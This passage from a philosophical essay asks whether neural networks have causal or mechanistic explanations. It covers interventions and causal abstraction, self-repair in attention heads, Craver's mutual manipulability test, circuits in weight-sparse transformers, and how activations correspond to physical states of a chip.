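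The result depended on the layer and the algorithm. These high scores come from the first layer, and no rotation of the second layer exceeded 0.67. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step reached at most 0.55 in any layer, although it also solves the task perfectly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues failed to split the part that represented "the first pair is the same" into parts for the separate objects. They conclude that the network represents the relation itself.

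This is good evidence that a network can learn the algorithm without anyone designing it, though the numbers are somewhat inflated. Each is the best of three attempts, measured on the same interventions that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to find the rotation. They also tried the method on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. It found nothing in small networks, but when the layer was far larger than the 16 numbers of input, accuracy rose well above chance. A large enough search can therefore make a network appear to follow an algorithm it never learned.

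A perfect score can also leave it unclear what a variable represents. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, as "someone in a taxi" implies "someone in a car". A rotation gave an accuracy of 1.00 for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But they could split this variable into separate representations of the two words with an accuracy of 0.98. The representation that had seemed to record a judgement about "taxi" and "car" mostly recorded which words they were.

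*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to a larger language model, Alpaca, by also learning how many dimensions each variable needs. This brings the method closer to the networks people use, but also makes the search less constrained.

Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves limit the claim that interventions are enough. If we only want to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more we could ask for than an algorithm that matches the network under interventions. But we usually also want to know what the network will do with new kinds of input or after further training, and they say this takes more than such an algorithm.

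### Can anyone intervene on a single neuron?

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, denies that most of these experiments are possible. He accepts Woodward's requirement that an intervention be surgical, but argues that a deep network has too many interconnected nodes for anyone to disentangle one node's value from the rest. Without surgical interventions, he says, nobody can find out how a network's output depends on its parts, so causal accounts cannot explain it.

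Grimsley develops this argument through two experiments that led the researchers who ran them to conclude that attention weights do not explain a network's outputs. An attention layer gives each word in a text a weight, and words with higher weights contribute more to the layer's output. For example, the word "waste" may have a high weight when a network judges a film review to be negative. Grimsley reports that Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the weights so that an irrelevant word such as "was" appeared important, and the network still gave the review an identical score. Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted many of the highest weights, and the output again stayed the same.

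Grimsley agrees with their conclusion but not their reasoning. He thinks they relied on an interventionist account without holding the other variables fixed, and that nobody could hold them fixed in a deep network. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten 2020) likewise asserts the "impossibility of causal explanations from attention layers" over text.

Yet Grimsley concedes that both experiments show that surgical intervention on attention weights is possible. He denies only that anyone could do the same to the rest of the network, and it is hard to see why. Attention weights, like all other activations, are numbers that the program calculates from other numbers and stores for later use. A programmer can overwrite any of them with a line of code. Cirillo and colleagues did this to a whole module of their sound classifier.

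An intervention on a neuron is no less surgical when the network has many connections. Setting the neuron's value cuts its dependence on earlier neurons, as with the override of h1 in the small network, and any resulting change in later neurons is part of the intervention's effect. More connections do make that effect harder to predict.

Grimsley also argues from definitions. He calls a system non-interpretable if nobody can establish a pattern of counterfactual dependence in it, and infers that non-interpretable systems have no causal explanation. The inference is valid, but it doesn't show that any particular network is non-interpretable in his sense. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, and they did establish a pattern of counterfactual dependence in the network that compares pairs.

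The attention experiments are better read as successful interventions with a limited result. On Woodward's account, X is a cause of Y if *some* intervention on X would change Y, but Jain and Wallace looked for changes that would leave the output the same. Such changes exist even where every part affects the output. In the small network that computes |x1 − x2|, the input (3, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. If we set both to 1, y is still 2, but if we set only h1 to 0, y falls to 0. So the experiments count against using attention weights to rank words by importance, but they don't show that the weights have no effect, let alone that networks lack causal explanations.

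A better version of Grimsley's worry starts from an observation by Cirillo and colleagues that a single neuron often responds to several concepts, which makes it difficult to test any one of them. Overwriting such a neuron is surgical for the neuron but not for the concept, just as a drug can reach exactly the right organ and still have side effects. The same thing happened in the network with rotated inputs, where changing h1 altered a mixture of x1 and x2. Rotating the activations back solved the problem. In a large network, researchers have to search for the right rotation and may not find it, but this is a practical difficulty rather than an impossibility.

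### Parts that look idle

Another objection is that an intervention can make a real cause look as if it does nothing. Transformers contain many attention heads, components that combine information from different positions in a text. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many heads in trained language models with little effect on performance. Some of those heads may be idle, but others may do important work that later parts of the network take over when the head is switched off. Researchers call this self-repair.

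A minimal case shows how this can happen. Let x be a positive input, m the main neuron and b a backup:

m = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − m)

y = m + b

If x is 2, then m is 2, b is 0 and y is 2, so the whole output comes from m. But if we set m to 0, b becomes 2 and y is still 2. Anyone who judged m by this test would conclude that it has no effect.

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. For example, an assassin shoots the victim while a second assassin waits, ready to fire if the first one misses. The first assassin is the killer, but simple counterfactual theories of causation have trouble accounting for this, because the victim would have died even without the first shot.

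Interventionists can answer by holding the backup, b, fixed. On Millière and Buckner's definition, m is a direct cause of y if y would change when m changed and *every other variable* stayed the same. If we keep b at 0, its value in the original run, and set m to 0, y falls from 2 to 0, so m is a direct cause of y. The original test was also too narrow, because switching a neuron off is only one way to intervene on it. If we set m to 5 and leave b free to respond, b stays at 0 and y rises to 5.

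*Causal Interventions*, a set of research notes, explains that a small drop in performance after removing a component can mean that the component was unimportant or that the rest of the network compensated, so the drop is only a lower bound on what the component did. The notes recommend also removing the component suspected of compensating and checking the results against activation patching.

This reply works in principle, but researchers have to know where to look for backups. The version of BERT that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Testing them in combination would mean testing 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and a component may have more than two backups. Researchers who test only single heads can be confident that a head matters if removing it changes the output, but they can't be confident that it is idle if the output stays the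 same.

Self-repair also shows that whether a part produced the output is a different question from whether the output depended on that part. In the minimal case, m produced the output, but the output would have been the same without it. An engineer could therefore remove m to shrink the network, but would have to mention m to explain how the network arrived at 2 on this occasion. Interventions can answer both questions, as long as researchers say what they held fixed.

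### Changing a machine or evaluating a function

Buijsman would accept all these experiments and still deny that they reveal causes. We worked out what happens when m is 0 by arithmetic alone, and no neuron existed for us to change. Geiger, Harding and Icard even say that implementation, on their account, is "a relationship between two abstract objects, namely causal models". They add that any precise claim about a physical object, such as a brain, must start by describing it mathematically in terms of causal models.

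This remark alone doesn't make their account non-causal. A causal model of the weather is also an abstract object, and changing the air pressure in its equations doesn't move any air. The model is causal because it represents the air and correctly describes what would happen if something changed the real pressure. The same test applies to a network, so we need to know what the detailed model L represents.

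It could represent a run. When researchers patch a network, their program writes a different number into a particular machine's memory, the chip carries out its remaining operations on that number, and a different output appears. The change in memory and its effect on the screen are both physical events. If L correctly describes how the machine would respond to such changes, and the circuit abstracts L, then the circuit also correctly describes those responses, at a coarser level.

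But L could also represent only the program. In that case, an intervention only changes a set of equations, as on Buijsman's reading. The definition of constructive abstraction is the same on both readings, because it compares H with L and does not test whether L is true of a machine. One could apply the definition again, with the network in place of H and a more detailed model of the chip's voltages in place of L. But at some point someone has to claim that a model is true of the physical chip, and that claim needs support from outside the theory of abstraction.

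Patching experiments can't tell us whether L is about a machine or about mathematics. Meteorologists who test a model of the weather may discover that it is wrong, but researchers who patch a network already know its rules, and the machine will follow them unless the hardware fails. With enough time, someone could work out the result of any patch by hand and get the same answer, apart from rounding. On either reading of L, the experiment can refute the simple algorithm H.

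Interventionism by itself doesn't settle the matter either. If causation required only definite answers to questions about what would happen under interventions, a calculation on paper and Halpern's proofs would both contain causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't count a recursive function as a computational model, because it specifies only which output goes with which input. This excludes bare functions but not structured computations, which can be just as abstract.

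Interventionists who don't want causes in pure mathematics must therefore also require that the variables stand for states of something that exists in time and can be changed. This condition is modest and fits Woodward's own examples of barometers, drugs and tides. A patched run on a hospital computer meets it if each activation corresponds to an identifiable state of the machine. Páez denies that anyone can establish this correspondence, and interventions on a network's equations can't prove him wrong.

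## The case that networks contain mechanisms at an abstract level

Patching can show that a component of a network affects the output without showing what the component does or how it works with other components. New mechanists expect an explanation to cover both. Several philosophers think researchers can meet this demand by looking for parts in the trained network that training has produced. Erasmus and colleagues took a network's entities to be its nodes and layers, which programmers lay out in advance. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, instead count as an entity anything that serves a particular function in the trained system, including groups of neurons and patterns spread over many neurons.

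Researchers usually describe these parts as features and circuits. A feature is something the network represents, such as a curve in a photograph, and a circuit is a set of connected components that computes some features from others. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" can mean either the curve or the pattern of activation that represents it. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of the representation and the curve its content. Only vehicles can be entities in a mechanism inside the network, because the curve is outside it. The activities are then the operations that produce one vehicle from others, and the weights supply much of the organisation.

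### Methods borrowed from biology

Kästner and Crook argue that a complex trained network is more like an organism than an ordinary piece of engineering. Nobody designed its internal organisation, so researchers have to discover it, and biologists already have methods for this. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2024) describes three steps. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler tasks, or the system itself into components. Localisation assigns each task to the component that performs it. Recomposition, which is optional, builds a working model from the identified parts.

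Both papers use the same example. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, and sorted the neurons into families that respond to features such as lines, colour contrasts and curves. They then traced the connections of the curve neurons back to the input. The earliest neurons respond to small striped patches, and later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, which the curve neurons then combine. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its plan takes only a few sentences to describe.

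The curve neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers also tested them with artificial curves. The neurons responded regardless of the shape's colour or whether it was filled in. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the plan they had found, and this network responded to the test images much as InceptionV1 did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test. It shows that the plan is enough to detect curves, but two networks can give the same responses in different ways, so the evidence that InceptionV1 follows the same plan comes mainly from its own connections.

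Kästner and Crook consider the objection that networks spread their processing over too many neurons to have separable parts. They reply that a part need not be a neuron, that systems can be more or less decomposable, and that only research can show how decomposable a given network is. Rabiza's second example supports the claim that parts need not be neurons. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic divided a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

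Behaviour also provides evidence about mechanisms. Williams and colleagues criticise treating the study of behaviour as a rival to the study of a network's insides. Behaviour shows researchers what needs explaining, and unusual errors can help them choose between hypotheses about how the network works. Kästner and Crook give the example of the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The finding explained the error and made similar ones predictable.

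However, if any pattern can count as a part, parts are too easy to find. Mechanists need a test that distinguishes the parts of a mechanism from everything else in the system.

### Craver's test for parts

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Many things inside the worm change as it retreats, but not all of them belong to the mechanism. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for which ones do, called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity. The sensory neuron ALML passes this test because disabling it disrupts the worm's retreat, and it fires when an experimenter makes the worm retreat by tapping its head.

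Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the last condition is incoherent if "change" means a Woodward intervention. Such an intervention would have to affect the neuron only through the worm's retreat. But the neuron's firing is part of the retreat, and a whole can't cause its own parts.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that wholes and parts do not cause each other. They reply that experimenters really intervene on the *input* to the process, here the tap on the head. Their revised test has four conditions:

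1. If an experimenter supplies the input but blocks the part's activity, the outcome changes or fails to occur.
2. If an experimenter stimulates the part directly, the outcome occurs.
3. If an experimenter supplies the input and the outcome occurs, the part is active.
4. The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and within an overlapping range.

The fourth condition excludes false matches. For example, brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the cell. But brushing never makes ALML fire fast enough to die, so these two facts do not together form a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons.

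A part that passes all four lies causally between the input and the outcome, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what makes it part of the mechanism. Passing their test is sufficient for belonging to a mechanism but not necessary. For example, removing one kidney may make no difference to the blood because the other takes over, even though both normally contribute. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, also fails the test. The bicycle can't work without it, but pedalling doesn't change it and stimulating it doesn't drive the bicycle.

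Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the revision solves the incoherence problem only by reducing the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation. If so, the test adds little to the interventionist account, since anyone who patches a network is already looking for what mediates between input and output. Craver and colleagues can reply that they require more than a pattern of interventions. They treat successful manipulation as *evidence* of a continuous productive process, and they hold that this process is what makes something a mechanism.

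### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, investigated how language models choose the closing mark. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made its role easier to trace.

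Researchers devised 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it when every other component was frozen at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which on the usual measure means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69. The resulting circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

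The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry single numbers into and out of the model's components. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses both. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a key and a value. It weights each position by comparing its key with a query from the current position, then outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key, so the head gives most weight to the opening mark. The second neuron supplies the value, so the head copies the *type* of mark, and the model predicts the matching one.

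Most of Craver and colleagues' conditions are easy to apply to the second neuron. Changing the opening quotation mark from double to single changes the neuron's activation from positive to negative, as the third condition requires. For the first condition, Gao and colleagues froze all the nodes of a circuit and left the rest of the model alone, and performance fell severely. This shows that the circuit as a whole is necessary, but not that each node is. The search for the smallest circuit provides some evidence about individual nodes, though the researchers had to remove a few unnecessary ones by hand.

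They also patched individual nodes to check their descriptions of what each one does. The crucial patch for the second condition would give the second neuron its double-mark value while the model reads a string that opened with a single mark. If their account is right, the model should close the string with a double mark. This patch would also satisfy the fourth condition, because the value comes from a normal run.

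The head's query shows why the test is not a necessary condition. The head needs the query to find the opening mark, but at the last position the query is the same positive number whichever mark opened the string. Like the bottom bracket, it doesn't change with the input, so the third experiment can't detect it.

Freezing the circuit matters because the search alone shows only what the circuit *can* do. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) distinguishes a circuit's faithfulness (how much performance survives when researchers disable everything else) from its necessity (how much performance the model loses when they disable the circuit). A faithful circuit may not be necessary, because other parts of the model can compensate when it is disabled, which is called self-repair.

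A second circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This mechanism led to the prediction that the model would mistake a nested list for a flat one if the text was long enough. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.1, which is below the threshold.

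Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake on long lists, even with all its other components working. This is stronger evidence than the fit to the original task, because they had not used the long lists to find the circuit.

Much of the models' behaviour remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses nine of these, and the model presumably uses the other 32 for other kinds of text. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't. The task also gives the model a choice between two closing marks, so the circuit explains which one it picks but not how it recognises that the string should end.

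### Mathematical objects with physical parts

These experiments establish what lies between input and output in the model's calculations. They show that there is a mechanism only if the calculations belong to something that can have one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree with themselves about this. They write that neural networks "are mathematical objects", namely deterministic functions, and that interpretability is unusual among the natural sciences because the things it studies are abstract rather than physical. But they also define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

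- They are model-level, which means that they explain the network and not the larger software system around it.
- They are ontic, which means that they "consist of real, physical entities".
- They are causal-mechanistic, which means that they follow a continuous causal chain from start to finish with no gaps.
- They are falsifiable.

Taken literally, these claims conflict. If a network is an abstract object, it has no physical parts, so an explanation in terms of its parts can't consist of physical entities.

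One solution is to drop the word "physical". To illustrate a causal explanation that is not ontic, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk. They reject this explanation because there is no aether, and in an appendix they defend only the claim that features are *real*. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not approximately true. They apply it first to networks, whose accurate predictions would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks, arguing that an explanation probably describes how the network works if it correctly predicts the activations in each layer and those activations behave as representations under intervention.

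This is a reasonable argument that an explanation is true, but it doesn't show that the explanation is causal. It would also be a miracle if a simple rule correctly predicted the next million terms of a mathematical sequence and was still wrong, yet the sequence is not physical and its terms do not cause one another. Features might be real in the same way, and Buijsman could accept that and still deny that they are causes.

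The better option is to keep "physical" and revise the claim that networks are functions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need to revise that claim anyway, because they call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, and a function by itself has no intermediate steps. The network must be at least a structured computation, and a machine must carry out that computation for the network to have physical parts.

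Their discussion of the "straightforward explanation" shows how the two descriptions are related. They use this term for the complete trace of a calculation, which they describe as a formal proof that the function gives a certain output for a certain input. In the small network with two inputs, the trace for (3, 1) is h1 = 2, h2 = 0, y = 2. As a proof, the trace shows that the output must be 2, and it does not describe physical entities or events in time. But if a laptop writes the same three lines to a file as it runs, the lines are also a record of physical states that the laptop went through.

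Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claims are therefore compatible if the mathematics specifies the network and the explanation is about machines that meet the specification. Reading them this way means giving up the literal claim that a network is a mathematical object, but little else in their paper depends on that claim.

### Parts that many materials could share

This reading has to answer the main objection to mechanisms in networks, that a mechanism's parts must exist in space and time. Páez argues from this requirement against Erasmus and colleagues. Rabiza discusses a related objection. Mechanists traditionally expect a complete explanation to describe the structure of the parts, but a description of a network contains no such details, and ordinary computers simulate its neurons by multiplying matrices instead of giving each one a physical counterpart.

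Rabiza's reply draws on Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of physical computation. Piccinini regards computational explanation as mechanistic, but denies that it is a kind of causal explanation. On his account, a computing system is a physical mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule that is sensitive to only some of the differences between them. In a digital chip, one range of voltages counts as 1 and another as 0. An activation of 2 might be stored as the binary digits 1 and 0, with a high voltage in one memory cell and a low voltage in the next. Magnetised spots or mechanical switches could store the same digits, so Piccinini calls such states medium-independent. A kidney's function is not medium-independent, because anything that performs it has to act on blood.

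A medium-independent description still limits which hardware can run the computation. The machine must have enough states that can vary separately, which Piccinini calls degrees of freedom, and it must be able to tell them apart reliably. To run the small network, a machine must be able to represent h1 as 2 while h2 is 0, and also the reverse, which a single on-off switch could not do. The parts of a computation are therefore physical and have a location on any particular machine, but the description leaves out where they are and what they are made of. Piccinini and Craver call a description with such omissions a mechanism sketch.

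An artificial neuron could be part of a mechanism even though an ordinary chip uses the same circuits for one neuron after another. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism is fundamentally a process, and that the same component can appear in it many times, as the heart does in the circulation of the blood. They also allow mechanisms that no single object contains, such as the erosion of a riverbank. A neuron could then be a stage in a run, when certain memory cells hold certain digits, rather than a permanent piece of the chip. Such stages are parts in a looser sense than the material objects most mechanists have in mind, but they still exist in space and time.

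The reply works only if someone can say which physical states correspond to which activations. Rabiza does not show this, but assumes in a footnote that artificial neurons are mathematical abstractions of hardware components.

Rabiza's second argument is less convincing. He points out that Piccinini applies the idea of a functional mechanism even to Turing machines (idealised computers with an endless tape) that nobody has built. Piccinini says they relate to real computers as geometrical triangles relate to triangular objects. But a geometrical triangle can't hold up a roof, and an unbuilt Turing machine likewise doesn't produce anything, so at most it describes a mechanism that could exist.

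Rabiza's final position is more cautious. He says there are good reasons to treat networks *as if* they were mechanisms, and that decomposition, localisation and recomposition are useful whether or not they really are. He is right that these methods are useful, but their success can't settle whether networks are mechanisms. Mathematicians also divide long proofs into lemmas, locate the step that needs a particular assumption and put the proof back together, although a proof is not a mechanism.

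### One function, many circuits

Philosophers call a function multiply realised when different arrangements can perform it. This is no problem for Piccinini when the arrangements differ only in their materials, but it is more of a problem inside a network. Suppose a model closes short strings with one circuit and long strings with another, and uses a third if either fails. Describing the first circuit would then explain little beyond the examples researchers used to find it.

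Tests in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) give little evidence about whether a good circuit would carry over to variants of a task, because the circuits tested were poor to begin with. The circuits were for completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name in the language model GPT-2. A faithfulness of 1 would normally mean that a circuit did as well as the whole model. A circuit that one method found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit that the same method found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85.

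Other experiments suggest that a network often has no second circuit ready to take over. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that disabling each of 75 circuits, in five models of different sizes, reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. This is weaker evidence if the circuits are large, since removing a large part of almost any machine will stop it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of how four models represent whether something is animate. The circuits that could do the task alone were often large and spread out, but disrupting only the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models.

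These results concern one network at a time, and another network might do the same task differently. Neuroscientists face this problem too, since no two animals have exactly the same neurons. Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that a mechanistic model should leave out such differences but remain "runnable", meaning detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour. To decide whether a model fits a brain, they propose the same kind of mapping that researchers use to compare two animals' brains.

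We can compare networks in the same way. In the version of the first small network with doubled and halved weights, halving the middle activations gives those of the original, so both networks have the same mechanism at a slightly more abstract level. The network with a single middle neuron, g, has a different mechanism, because switching off g doesn't affect the output as switching off h1 does, and no rescaling can change that. Multiple realisation is therefore sometimes superficial and sometimes involves a different mechanism.

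An explanation that applies to only one of these mechanisms is still an explanation. An account of how *C. elegans* backs away from a touch can be true even though other animals retreat in other ways. Its scope is limited, and researchers have to find out how far it extends. Kästner and Crook are optimistic that such explanations will extend widely. They cite a principle from Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways.

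The evidence from weight-sparse models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake with long nested lists, which suggests that they too average over the text, although different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in sparse models have an identifiable role, which is not true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also say that sparse models are very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and their attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one are still preliminary. For now, a circuit in a sparse model is a hypothesis about ordinary models that researchers have to test by intervening on those models directly.

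## Which physical events in a computer count as causal processes

Mechanists and interventionists can both claim that a network's outputs have causal explanations if its activations correspond to physical states of the machine that runs it. Páez accepts that a chip contains genuine causal processes but denies that anyone can match them to the network's operations. We can test that denial by following one calculation through a chip for the small network with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2.

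### The input (3, 1) on a simple chip

Suppose a processor stores each number as eight binary digits, or bits. It stores 3 as 00000011 and 1 as 00000001. In the usual scheme, negative numbers begin with a 1, and −1 is 11111111, −2 is 11111110 and −3 is 11111101. Each number is stored in a memory location, which is identified by its own number, called an address.

To calculate h1, the processor copies x1 and x2 from memory into registers, which are small, fast stores beside its arithmetic circuits. It multiplies them by their weights, 1 and −1, and sends the products, 3 and −1, to an adder. The adder works from right to left and passes a carry from each column to the next. The full sum in binary is 100000010, but the adder has room for only eight bits, so it drops the leftmost bit and leaves 00000010, which is 2.

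For ReLU, the processor only has to check the first bit. If that bit is 1, the processor replaces the number with 00000000. Otherwise, it leaves the number unchanged. It then writes the result to the address for h1 and starts on h2.

| Sum | Output of the adder | Written to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + (−1) | 00000010 (2) | h1 = 00000010 |
| −3 + 1 | 11111110 (−2) | h2 = 00000000 |
| 2 + 0 | 00000010 (2) | y = 00000010 |

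The same adder produces all three sums. While it works on h2, all that remains of h1 is the charges in eight memory cells. The neuron h1 is therefore a series of events in circuits that do other work before and afterwards, not a part of the chip in the way a valve is part of an engine. Most large networks run on graphics processors, where thousands of multiplying circuits work in parallel, but these networks have so many weights that each circuit still handles many neurons in turn.

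### Charges, pulses and numbers

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit in a tiny capacitor, a component that can hold electric charge. In the simplest arrangement, a charged capacitor stands for 1 and an uncharged one for 0. Dowe would count both as causal processes, because even an uncharged capacitor has mass and energy. Salmon's stricter account also requires a quantity such as charge to stay the same without outside help, and the charge in a memory cell leaks. He could ignore the leak over a very short time, but over longer periods a circuit has to read each cell and restore its charge, typically every 64 milliseconds. A bit that stays in memory for a second is therefore a chain of about 16 short processes separated by interactions.

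The refresh circuit restores whatever state it finds, so this chain passes a change along, unlike Salmon's moving spot of light. If a fault empties a charged cell, the circuit keeps it empty. The change lasts only because of repeated interactions, which Salmon's original test for a mark forbids, but each stage still causes the next.

Reading a memory cell is a causal interaction for both Salmon and Dowe. Charge flows between the capacitor and a wire, and an amplifier detects and boosts the small change in the wire's voltage. When engineers say that the number 3 moves from memory to a register, no conserved quantity travels that whole path. The energy that reaches the register comes from the power supply, and the memory still holds 3 afterwards. The number's movement is a pattern in a chain of processes and interactions, not itself a process or an interaction.

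The arithmetic circuits raise a different problem because they work partly by prevention. They consist of transistors, which are switches that a voltage opens or closes to control a current. On both Salmon's and Dowe's accounts, a current that flows through a transistor and charges a wire involves causal interactions. But in standard chips, a circuit produces a 1 by connecting its output wire to the power supply and disconnecting it from the ground. The second switch contributes by preventing the charge from draining away, and Dowe classes prevention as quasi-causation. So on his account, explaining even a single bit involves both causation and quasi-causation. Woodward's account doesn't need this distinction, because changing either switch would change the output.

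### From a line of code to a memory cell

Páez writes that there is "no way to establish correlations" between causal processes in the hardware and operations in a network's hidden layers, but programmers routinely rely on such correlations. A program called a compiler translates each line of code into instructions for the processor. It can also record which instructions came from which line, and where the machine will hold each variable at each stage. The operating system keeps a table that links the program's addresses to physical memory addresses, and the memory hardware links those physical addresses to particular rows and columns of cells.

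With a debugger, a tool for finding errors in programs, a programmer can pause the small network just after it calculates h1, use the compiler's record to find where h1 is stored, and read 00000010 there. If the programmer then writes 00000101 in that location and lets the program continue, the screen will show 5. This is an intervention on a physical state, and it has the effect that follows from the network's rules. Researchers who patch an activation in a language model do the same thing on a larger scale.

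Páez supports his claim by citing Durán's *Computer Simulations in Science and Engineering* (2018), but the book's account of compilers counts against it. Durán distinguishes an algorithm, which is abstract and has no causes or effects, from a "computer process", which is a series of physical states. He traces a program for 2 + 2 down to the patterns 00000010 and 00000100 and the adder that links them. He concludes that algorithms and computer processes are different kinds of thing, but that the process physically realises what the algorithm encodes, as long as the compiler and the machine work properly. If he is right, the two must correspond in some way.

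The correspondence is sometimes incomplete. To save time, compilers and programmers often merge several steps, so that an intermediate value exists only briefly in a register or never exists at all. For example, the textbook procedure for running a transformer calculates all the attention weights before it uses any of them. FlashAttention, a widely used method that Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead works through the words in blocks, keeps running totals and divides by the overall total only at the end. The output is the same apart from rounding, but the final attention weights never appear in the machine. An explanation that cites those weights as physical causes is therefore false of a run that uses FlashAttention, though it may be true of a run of the slower textbook program.

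Páez is therefore right that we can't assume a number in the equations has a physical counterpart in the computer. But anyone with the compiled program can find out which activations have one, and many do.

He also says that knowledge of the hardware would only add "a new layer of uncertainty and complexity". Durán has a similar worry about Wendy Parker's argument in *Does matter really matter?* (2009) that computer simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense. On her account, the researcher sets the state of a physical computer, lets it run and observes how its memory and display change. Durán objects that people cannot observe a computer's internal states unaided, and that even with another computer's help it is unclear why these states would matter for understanding the results. His objection is fair for most questions about a network, but a physical state can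 be a cause even if knowing about it is usually unhelpful, and Durán accepts that hardware failures and rounding do affect results.

### Different hardware on every run

According to Páez, Durán also argues that a machine uses a different set of physical elements each time it runs an algorithm, so physical interactions in the computer underdetermine the computational result.

The premise is often true. The laptop may store h1 in one row of memory cells on Tuesday and in another on Wednesday. But on each day, the charges in the cells and the state of the circuits are enough to make the screen show 2. Different physical events therefore lead to the same result, whereas underdetermination would require the same physical events to be compatible with different results. Similarly, letters from London to Edinburgh may travel in different vans each day, and each letter's arrival still has a causal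 explanation.

So the argument shows only that a computation is multiply realised, and most of the interesting things people explain causally are multiply realised too. Multiple realisation does limit what a trace of the hardware can explain. A list of the memory cells used on Tuesday explains why the laptop showed 2 that day, but not why the network shows 2 every time it receives (3, 1). To explain that, we need something the runs have in common, such as the fact that each time some group of cells held the pattern for 2 and affected the adder accordingly.

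A better argument for underdetermination is that the eight charges alone don't determine which number the cells hold. The pattern 11111110 stands for −2 in the scheme above, but for 254 in the scheme for numbers that are never negative. Some philosophers go much further and argue that almost any object can be interpreted as running almost any program. In this case, though, the rest of the machine narrows the choice. The circuit for ReLU replaces any pattern that begins with 1 by zeros, which makes sense if such patterns stand for negative numbers but not if they stand for large positive ones. This underdetermination also doesn't depend on using different physical elements, since it would arise on a machine that used the same cells every time.

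### When a fault changes the answer

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a mathematical proof about a program cannot guarantee what a computer will do, because a physical machine is subject to causes that the proof leaves out. Durán recounts that many computer scientists were outraged. Some replied that the same argument would undermine mathematics, since mathematicians also depend on physical things, such as brains and calculators. Durán agrees with Fetzer that programs and physical processes need different treatment and that testing is indispensable, but he still thinks a machine running a verified program normally deserves trust.

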